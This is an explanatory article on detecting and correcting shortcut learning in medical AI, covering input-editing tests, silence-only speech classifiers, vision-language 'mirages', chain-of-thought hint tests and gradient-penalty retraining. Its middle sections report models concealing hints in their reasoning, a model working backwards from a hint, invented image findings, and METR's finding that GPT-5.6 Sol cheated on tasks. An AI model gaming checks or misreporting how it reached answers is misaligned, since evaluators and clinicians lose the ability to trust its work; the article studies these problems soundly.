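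Small groups also make the test's results less precise. A random test set would include about 20 ill patients from hospital B. If the model detects 16 of 20, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anything from 56% to 94%. Like the data audit, the test covers only recorded features.

### Changing part of the film

Developers can test a suspected feature more directly by editing the input. If they replace the letter A with a B and leave the rest of the film alone, any change in the output must come from the edit, not from differences between patients, scanners or labels.

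The edit itself may change a model's output, for example by leaving an unnatural edge around the pasted letter. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues compared their edits with random ones. They took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The marker from the positive X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 on the negative one by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds on the positive X-ray by about 280. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds on the negative X-ray by more than the marker had, and none lowered the odds on the positive one by as much.

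They tested the patient's position in the same way. In the positive films, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge, so they moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative film up to the top corners. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Position has no medical bearing on COVID-19, but it differed between the sources.

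To find features worth editing, the researchers had also trained a pair of networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and back. These networks altered the markers and the image edges, but also the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease. The classifiers usually changed their answers on the converted films. Because the conversion changed many features at once, the researchers needed the single edits to find out which ones mattered.

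Developers can also cover part of the image. Haynes and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well. A model that still recognises a lung disease with the lungs hidden must be getting its answers from somewhere else in the image. (The same idea works for models that answer questions about a picture, by withholding the picture.)

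But a model that produces such a result may still use the lungs when they are visible. With the lungs covered, the invented model that uses both the letter and the shadow would detect no shadows. It would give every film from hospital A a 50% chance of pneumonia and every film from hospital B a 3% chance. With its 40% cut-off, it would be right 85% of the time, the same as the marker rule. To tell the two apart, the developers would have to cover the letter instead and check whether the model still ranks ill patients above healthy ones.

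A model that fails when the lungs are covered may have relied on them, or it may have failed because the large black patch was unlike anything in its training films. Covering an equally large area elsewhere helps distinguish these explanations. Some features, such as signs of the patient's race, are spread too widely over the film to cover.

### Diagnosing illness from silence

Researchers hope to detect conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease from speech recordings. A speech classifier can be tested by removing the speech, much as an image classifier can be tested by covering the lungs. According to Jouaiti and Ma, an earlier study did this with a widely used collection of Alzheimer's recordings and achieved almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone.

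Jouaiti and Ma repeated the test on five other collections. They used software to find the parts without speech, joined these together, and trained a classifier on them. They trained others on the full recordings and on the first second of each, which in most of the collections usually contained no speech. No speaker appeared in both training and test data. They scored the classifiers by weighted F1, which combines how many of the reported cases are real with how many real cases the classifier finds, averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1. With one of their three ways of representing sound, a network called wav2vec 2.0, the scores were:

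| Collection | Prediction | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

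UCLASS contains only recordings of people who stutter, so the researchers used it to predict the recording site instead of a diagnosis. Predictions from silence were better than predictions from the full recordings, which confirms that background sound carries information about the site.

When the recordings were unprocessed, silence matched or beat full recordings in TORGO with all three representations of sound and in DAIC-WOZ with two. Silence always did worse in both Parkinson's collections, although in NeuroVoz the difference was sometimes only 0.01. These results for the diagnoses are more mixed than the paper's summary, according to which silence frequently matched or beat full recordings across all the datasets.

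The depression result is also weaker than it looks. About three quarters of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66. Using the full recordings raised the score only to 0.74, so there is little performance above that baseline for a shortcut to explain. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and the fifth set aside for testing amounts to three people.

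TORGO is still the most worrying case. Loudness was the most important feature in one of its classifiers, and loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. When the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same average loudness, a classifier given only the silent parts still scored 0.92. Part of that score could reflect dysarthria itself, which can affect breathing, because a breath may remain in a "silent" segment. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify where the information came from.

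They also trained separate classifiers on the silence. Those classifiers' scores show that the collections contain clues outside speech, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings relies on them. To find that out, developers would have to change the background of a recording without changing the voice and check whether the finished classifier's output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

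### How often researchers run these tests

A review by Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues found that most medical-imaging studies skip such tests. The papers it analysed in detail offered methods for detecting or reducing shortcuts, so the review is a better guide to those methods than to exactly how many studies skip the tests. Its conclusion still fits the history of the COVID-19 classifiers, whose developers often published high scores on X-rays from the same sources as the training data.

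Testing at a new hospital takes time, because another institution has to share its films and label them in a comparable way. The other two tests need no new patients. Hospitals A and B could calculate the AUC separately for each hospital from the test scores they already have, and swap the letters on a few hundred films with ordinary image-editing software.

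## Testing models that state their own reasons

A language model can write a justification alongside its answer, and a vision-language model can do the same for an image. Suppose the two hospitals replace their classifier with a vision-language model. Given a film from hospital A, it writes, "Pneumonia, because there is a shadow on the lower left lung." Nothing guarantees that the shadow affected the diagnosis, even though this looks like the answer the hospital owed its patient. The model produces this justification as it produces any other text, and it may have based the diagnosis on the letter A instead.

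Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A fluent and medically sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. The explanation is a hypothesis about the model, like a heatmap from an attribution method, and developers have to test it by changing the input.

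### Describing images that are not there

The simplest change is to withhold the image. For *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any images. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They defined a *mirage* as an answer that describes the missing image without expressing doubt. Another model, GPT-5, checked each answer for doubt or a remark that the image was missing, and the researchers counted answers with neither as mirages.

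Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that researchers tested 12 models, which produced mirages, or descriptions of non-existent images, over 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions were often very specific. Asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro counted 98 people in a non-existent crowd.

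The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, as software might when an upload fails. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. When prompts did not say an image was attached, ordinary chat interfaces produced mirages less often than the interfaces programmers use.

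### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without the images is luck. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions, so guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the images would keep about 63% of its accuracy by guessing without them. MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, gives stronger evidence because it has five options per question, so guessing scores 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them.

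Asadi and colleagues claim that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Counts from another experiment in the same preprint don't fit this claim, because Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

Models can infer answers from the wording of the questions, the answer options and how common each disease is, and some may have seen the questions in training. To test how well a model could do from the text alone, the researchers trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in the questions, much as the marker rule uses the letters on the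 films, and it could not diagnose a patient from a film.

The researchers also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The fall exaggerates the problem, partly because three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of the questions, even if the text held no clues. The procedure also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 has already got wrong once.

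To find questions that can be answered without an image, some benchmark developers tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This method may miss some of them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 subjects and better in five when told to guess than when they left out the image without telling it. They suspect that the model works differently in the two situations, but they did not examine its internal computation.

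These tests, like covering the lungs on an X-ray, don't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up, compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image. The hospitals could instead swap an ill patient's X-ray for a healthy patient's and ask the same question. If the model still describes a shadow on the lower left lung, its description did not come from the X-ray.

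### Planting a hint

A similar test works for text. Suppose the referral letter sent with a film says that the family doctor suspects pneumonia. The hospitals can run the model with and without that sentence. If the diagnosis changes, the sentence influenced it, and a justification that mentions only a shadow is incomplete.

Researchers usually run this *hint test* on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
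2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available on 498 questions, with six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. One kind only reordered the options, so he left it out of the comparison of disclosure rates. The other five changed 10,276 answers:

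| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

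Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not clearly more likely to disclose it.

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, was the judge for the figures above. A second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The wording of the hint may also matter. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit. A disclosure rate therefore describes a model under a particular test, and it would be risky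 to assume the same rate for referral letters.

Which text the user sees also matters. Many models produce a long draft, often called thinking tokens, before the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the draft and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. Only the draft contained such words in 55.4% of the cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. A doctor who saw only the final answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Searching for keywords is crude, though, and an answer may omit the hint simply because it is short.

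Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably reveal what led to it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning traces, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the models' outputs, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked for an explanation, and did so even less often when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

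### Answers that settle too early

Young's hints led to wrong answers, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch. Reliance on a hint that points to the correct answer is harder to detect, because the model still answers correctly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied such cases in mathematics and programming. They define *shortcut reasoning* as plausible-looking written reasoning whose answer passes the check when a hint or loophole is present but fails once the researchers remove it. A model may also fail a hard question the second time by chance, so testers should repeat both runs.

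The researchers set up three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer. In the second, they trained a model on mathematics problems in which each problem's index number was its answer. In the third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5.

They expected a model that takes a shortcut to settle on its answer before the written steps could have justified it. To measure this, they cut off the reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. They then calculated its confidence from the probabilities *p*ᵢ that it assigned to each possible next piece of text:

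*C* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*C* is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option, and about −1.39 if it splits the probability equally among four. Confidence tended to be high from early on in shortcut reasoning and to rise gradually otherwise.

The researchers reduced each confidence curve to a single score and tested how well that score separated the two kinds of reasoning in three small models. For mathematics, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 with the professor's hint, 0.86 to 0.94 with the index numbers and 0.90 to 0.95 with the faulty checker. For programming, it was only 0.64 to 0.77. A language model that read only the written reasoning was generally worse at spotting shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that looks sound but doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer.

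A model may also settle quickly on an easy question, so early confidence does not prove that it used a shortcut. The researchers chose their cut-off between normal and suspicious using examples whose status they already knew, and a hospital with an unknown shortcut would have no such examples. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

### Whether cheating counts as success

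The faulty checker in Zhang and colleagues' third experiment raises the question of whether to count a model's answer if it passes the check by a forbidden method. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether it counted such answers.

METR gives models software tasks and reports a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World.

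METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's tasks are also mostly too short for such estimates. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the data.

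Counting cheating as success measures how often a model can get a result past the checker, while counting it as failure measures how often the model passes without detected cheating. The second score can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have done the task without cheating, or overstate it, because undetected cheating still counts as success. Evaluators have to decide which methods are acceptable before they can interpret a score, and then look for evidence of which method each attempt used.

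### How a model added 36 and 59

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right and there is no hint or loophole. Barez and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved problems such as 36 + 59. Some internal features worked like a lookup table, responding to the addition of "something near 36" and "something near 60", while others calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the 1, without mentioning the lookup.

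The lookup may be perfectly reliable, so this case is evidence of an inaccurate explanation, not of a shortcut. But if a model can be wrong about how it adds, the hospitals can't assume that it accurately explains how it reached a diagnosis.

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that appeared to work forwards to 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

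Training may encourage such explanations. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) argues that rewarding models for reasoning that people find convincing can improve how the reasoning looks without making the underlying computation any more visible. She presents this as a new instance of the Clever Hans lesson. Researchers still often take the explanations at face value. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on chains of thought as an account of how a model works.

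### Incomplete explanations as evidence

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs so many calculations that any readable account must omit most of them. An account that omits the hint may still describe steps that influenced the answer.

The researchers tested this on three small models. At least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint, which made them unfaithful by the usual standard. In many settings, replacing such explanations with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers. In a further analysis, the researchers found that a hint can influence the answer partly through the written steps even when those steps never mention it.

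Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that many explanations were merely incomplete. But if each explanation had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 88% of the time. A patient normally receives only one explanation, which would then omit the professor seven times out of eight. For hints in data tags or visual marks, generating more explanations hardly helped.

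Their argument does establish that omitting a hint is not enough reason to dismiss the rest of an explanation. Barez and colleagues agree that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring if people verify it before relying on it as an account of the model. In Young's tests, the drafts mentioned the hint often enough that a reader would have discovered much of its influence.

The hospitals can accept an explanation that omits thousands of calculations about the edges of a shadow, but not one that omits the letter A. Finding a shortcut requires evidence about the process behind a decision, although under one proposal a justification need not match that process. If the model's draft mentions the letter or the referral note, the hospitals have a possible shortcut to investigate. If it mentions only the shadow, they still have to swap the letter, remove the note and see whether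 the diagnosis changes.

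## Training a model not to use features marked as illegitimate

Suppose swapping the letters on the films shows that the pneumonia classifier relies on them. The hospitals' record forbids using the letter, so the developers have to retrain the model. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a way to build such a prohibition into training. Someone marks the forbidden part of each image, and the training procedure penalizes the model when its output is sensitive to that part.

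Painting over the letter would be simpler, and may be better for a metal letter in a known corner. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people may draw the markings imprecisely. Deleting everything inside a badly drawn outline could destroy real evidence, whereas a penalty only discourages the model from using it.

### The mask and the loss

A *mask* is a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 for every forbidden pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. A *loss* is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Ross and colleagues add up three quantities:

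*L* = prediction error + λ₁ · gradient penalty + λ₂ · weight penalty

- prediction error = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ
- gradient penalty = Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²
- weight penalty = Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* indexes the films, *k* the categories and *j* the pixels. The mask is *A*, the brightness of a pixel is *x*, and θᵢ is one of the network's weights. The model gives film *n* a probability *p*ₙₖ of belonging to category *k*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the right category and 0 otherwise.

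The prediction error is the same as in ordinary training and depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A film from an ill patient adds 0.11 to the error if the model puts the chance of illness at 90%, and 0.69 if it puts the chance at 50%.

The gradient penalty uses the input gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in one pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the mask removes the permitted pixels from the sum. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally, and means that one large gradient adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total size.

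The weight penalty discourages large weights anywhere in the network, regardless of which features they respond to. Developers commonly use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on the lungs instead, because a good model's gradients are often small when it is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Their method also doesn't need a mask for every film, because a film without one has zeros throughout the grid and adds nothing to the gradient penalty.

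### A case worked by hand

A model with two inputs shows what the gradient penalty measures. Let *s* be the strength of the lung shadow, and let *t* be 1 if the film has the letter A and 0 if the corner is blank. A logistic model calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *v* · *s* + *w* · *t* + *b*

and reports *p* as the chance of pneumonia. The weights are *v* and *w*, and *b* is a constant. There are two categories, so the summed log-probabilities are log *p* + log(1 − *p*). When *t* changes, log *p* changes at the rate (1 − *p*)*w* and log(1 − *p*) at the rate −*pw*. Adding them gives the penalised gradient:

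(1 − *p*)*w* − *pw* = (1 − 2*p*)*w*

If the letter has a weight of 2 and the model predicts a 90% chance of pneumonia, the gradient is (1 − 1.8) × 2 = −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56. The table compares the penalty with the effect of erasing the letter, for films on which the model is more or less confident.

| Chance of pneumonia with the letter | Penalty | Chance after erasing the letter |
|---|---|---|
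| 50% | 0 | 12% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 55% |
| 99% | 3.84 | 93% |

For the film at 50%, the penalty is zero however large the weight, because the effects on the two log-probabilities cancel. But erasing the letter makes the most difference on that film, and the penalty is highest for the film where erasing it makes the least difference.

The method still works on this model because the letter has the same weight for every film. The model will give some films probabilities far from 50%, and the penalty on those films pushes the shared weight towards zero. A deep network is less constrained because it can respond to the letter differently on different films.

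Ross and colleagues could have penalised the gradient of the probability itself, *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, but this has the opposite weakness. The gradient is 0.5 for the film at 50% but only 0.02 for the film at 99%, so the penalty would hardly affect confident answers. They chose the summed log-probabilities because these worked best in practice.

### How strong to make the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. That would fail here, because the held-out films carry the same informative letters as the training films. A model trained with little or no penalty would probably score best.

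Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the gradient penalty, after multiplication by λ₁, are about equally large. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. For the film at 90%, λ₁ would be about 0.04, but most of their experiments used 1,000, so developers can't copy the value from one model to another. If λ₁ is far too large, the prediction error hardly matters and the model does no better than guessing. For example, the logistic model could avoid the penalty completely by outputting 50% for everyone.

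### Decoy patches

To test the method, Ross and colleagues planted a shortcut in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the squares, their network scored 96% on test pictures. With them, it scored 99.6% in training but 55% in the test. When they marked the squares as illegitimate and added the gradient penalty, the test score returned to about 96%.

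Other researchers have repeated the experiment while testing methods of their own. They include Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, who used pictures of clothing. A more recent version comes from Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. All of them measured accuracy on pictures in which the patch no longer indicated the answer:

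| Experiment | Pictures | Ordinary training | With the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Digits | 55% | About 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Digits | 60% | 99% |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Clothing | 48% | 85% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, average over groups | Digits | 64% | 92% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, worst group | Digits | 22% | 85% |

The result is therefore easy to reproduce, but a decoy patch is also a very easy case. It sits in a corner and never touches the digit, and the researchers know exactly which pixels to mask because they added the patch themselves.

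Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty on a table that joined 30 measurements of breast tumours to four measurements of iris flowers, so that either set could indicate the category. A network trained without the penalty scored 92% on new cases, but 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements. After training with the penalty applied to the iris measurements, the network scored almost the same with and without them.

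A third experiment used tiny coloured pictures that two rules classified equally well. One rule compared the four corner pixels and the other compared three pixels at the top. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. With the corners masked, it learned the other rule. Masking the corners in about 5% of the training pictures was enough, or in 0.2% if every batch included some masked pictures.

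### Finding alternatives without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which part of an image to forbid. Ross and colleagues suggest letting a first model draw the mask for a second:

1. Train a model without any mask.
2. On each training case, mask the inputs with the largest gradients. They usually masked those with at least 67% of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new model with that mask.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.
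5. Ask an expert which of the resulting models uses the best grounds.

On the coloured pictures, the second model learned the rule at the top. The third had no useful rule left to learn and did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as a network trained without squares, but some later models used the squares again.

In the hospital example, the first model might rely on the corner of the film and the second on the lungs. A radiologist could then compare the two, starting with the films on which they disagree. The procedure does not determine which model is acceptable, so it helps only if one of them relies on something acceptable and the radiologist can recognise it.

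### Penalties on influence and on contributions

Later researchers still penalised bad explanations but replaced the input gradient. Shao and colleagues (2021), cited by Ghitu and colleagues, used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less, or had slightly different pixels. Influence functions therefore include how the training films shaped the model, which an input gradient leaves out because it treats the weights as fixed. If altering the letter on a training film would have led to a noticeably different model, the letter affected what the network learned. Influence functions take a lot of computation for large networks because they depend on how the loss curves as the weights change together.

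Rieger and colleagues wanted to repair several practical faults. Penalising a gradient requires the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute and can more than double the memory that training needs. An input gradient also considers pixels one at a time, although a shape depends on how pixels combine. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), divides the network's output into two parts:

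output = β + γ

β is what a chosen group of inputs contributed, and γ is everything else. In the tiny network that illustrated relevance propagation, the output was 11, of which the letter accounted for 8. So β would be 8 and γ would be 3. Developers set a target for β, usually zero for a forbidden feature, and the penalty grows with the distance from the target. The software calculates β on the ordinary forward pass through the network, layer by layer.

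Rieger and colleagues tested a colour shortcut by giving each digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours in the test. A network trained without a penalty had an accuracy of 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it classified the digits by colour. Adding the gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. With CDEP, the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and accuracy rose to 31%.

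They also tested CDEP on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. On test photographs without patches, the results were:

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, all photographs | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the affected photographs worked nearly as well. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced the researchers to train in small batches and prevented them from trying many settings. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that CDEP needs custom rules for each type of layer, which may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

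Setting a target for β can also make a model use a feature more. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. An ordinary network recommended jail for 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race changed these figures only to 44% and 23%. When the researchers instead made the network give more importance to race and its interactions with other features, the figures were 39% and 20%, and accuracy did not fall. Since a penalty on explanations can make a model rely on race either more or less, someone has to decide which is right before training it.

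### Letting an expert correct the model during training

The original method requires people to draw masks before they have seen what the model does. Schramowski and colleagues instead put an expert into the training loop, an approach called *explanatory interactive learning*. At each step the model picks a case, predicts its category and shows a heatmap. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks that part. Training then continues with the correction, either as a mask for the gradient penalty or as altered copies of the image.

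They also applied the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. That layer responds to larger visual structures but still records where they are, so the penalty applies to something more like a leaf spot than a single pixel.

Their main test concerned a disease of sugar beet. Biologists cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel and took both ordinary colour images and *hyperspectral* images, which record many more wavelengths of light. A network classified the hyperspectral images with 99% accuracy, but heatmaps showed that it recognised infected leaves by the gel around them, even when the leaves had visible spots.

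A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a prediction, so the researchers made masks that marked it as off limits. After retraining, the network's heatmaps highlighted the leaves, often at the disease spots, and accuracy was 95%. The researchers had no test images free of the gel, so they replaced the background with a uniform average. With one kind of average, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. With another, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the retrained one 82%. These scores are better evidence than the heatmaps that the retraining worked, because neither network could use the gel.

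The network for ordinary colour images never fully stopped using the gel background, whatever settings the researchers tried. They suggest that infected and healthy leaves are harder to tell apart in ordinary colour, so the leaves gave the network less information to use instead.

The researchers also revisited the photographer's tag on pictures of horses. Their network learned to use the tag, and after a correction the heatmaps no longer highlighted it. Accuracy on a five-category test fell from 78% to 73%. Losing the tag as a clue would explain part of that fall, but the penalty may also have damaged useful features, and heatmaps alone can't show whether it did.

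These experiments simulated the interaction with an expert. In the benchmark tests, a program stood in for the expert and never made a mistake, and in the sugar beet experiment, one general rule supplied all the masks. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) likewise takes its corrections from ready-made outlines. It is much less clear how well the method works with a busy radiologist who sometimes marks the wrong thing.

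### When a small gradient hides reliance

A model can still use the letter after being trained with a penalty on the gradient at the training films. The gradient is zero when a network ignores the letter, but also when it already responds as strongly as it can to any legible letter. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the network's response around the letters it has seen, without making the network ignore them.

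Ghitu and colleagues address this by searching the neighbourhood of each film. They penalise

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖

In this expression, *f* is the model's output, *m* is the mask, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change no larger than ε. The penalty is the largest gradient on the forbidden pixels that any permitted change to those pixels can produce. If ε is large enough, the search includes changes that nearly erase the letter, where the output does respond to those pixels. Such a search would also detect the logistic model's use of the letter when its predicted probability is 50%, because erasing the letter lowers the probability to 12%, where the squared gradient is 2.32 instead of zero.

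Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. One samples random changes and another climbs towards larger gradients step by step, but both can miss the maximum. The third calculates a guaranteed upper limit, which is usually too high. They measured worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions and on microscope images of plant leaves:

| Training | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
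|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 53% |
| Original gradient penalty | 63% | 65% |
| Search by random sampling | 78% | 66% |
| Search by climbing | 67% | 79% |
| Guaranteed upper limit | 72% | 82% |

Every version beat the original penalty, but the best one depended on the dataset, and some results varied widely from run to run. For random sampling on the plant images, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points. The version with a guaranteed limit lost accuracy quickly when the researchers changed the size of the network.

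Ghitu and colleagues gave the older methods masks for fewer and fewer of the training digits while keeping the weight penalty fixed, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed. When they changed the weight penalty, worst-group accuracy fell quickly. They conclude that the weight penalty may have produced much of the improvement that researchers had credited to the masks, or at least that the older methods need it. A test of a mask-based repair should therefore include a model trained with the same weight penalty and no masks.

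### Better heatmaps without better decisions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined whether these penalties change what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with the clothing category, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained some models with a heatmap penalty that either discouraged scores outside the clothing's outline or rewarded a match with it. For other models, they used the outlines to make extra training copies of the pictures that showed only the clothing.

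The heatmap penalties increased the average share of the heatmap inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points. But when the shortcut no longer indicated the category, they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for training on the clothing alone. The setup favored all the methods, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength based on accuracy on that same test.

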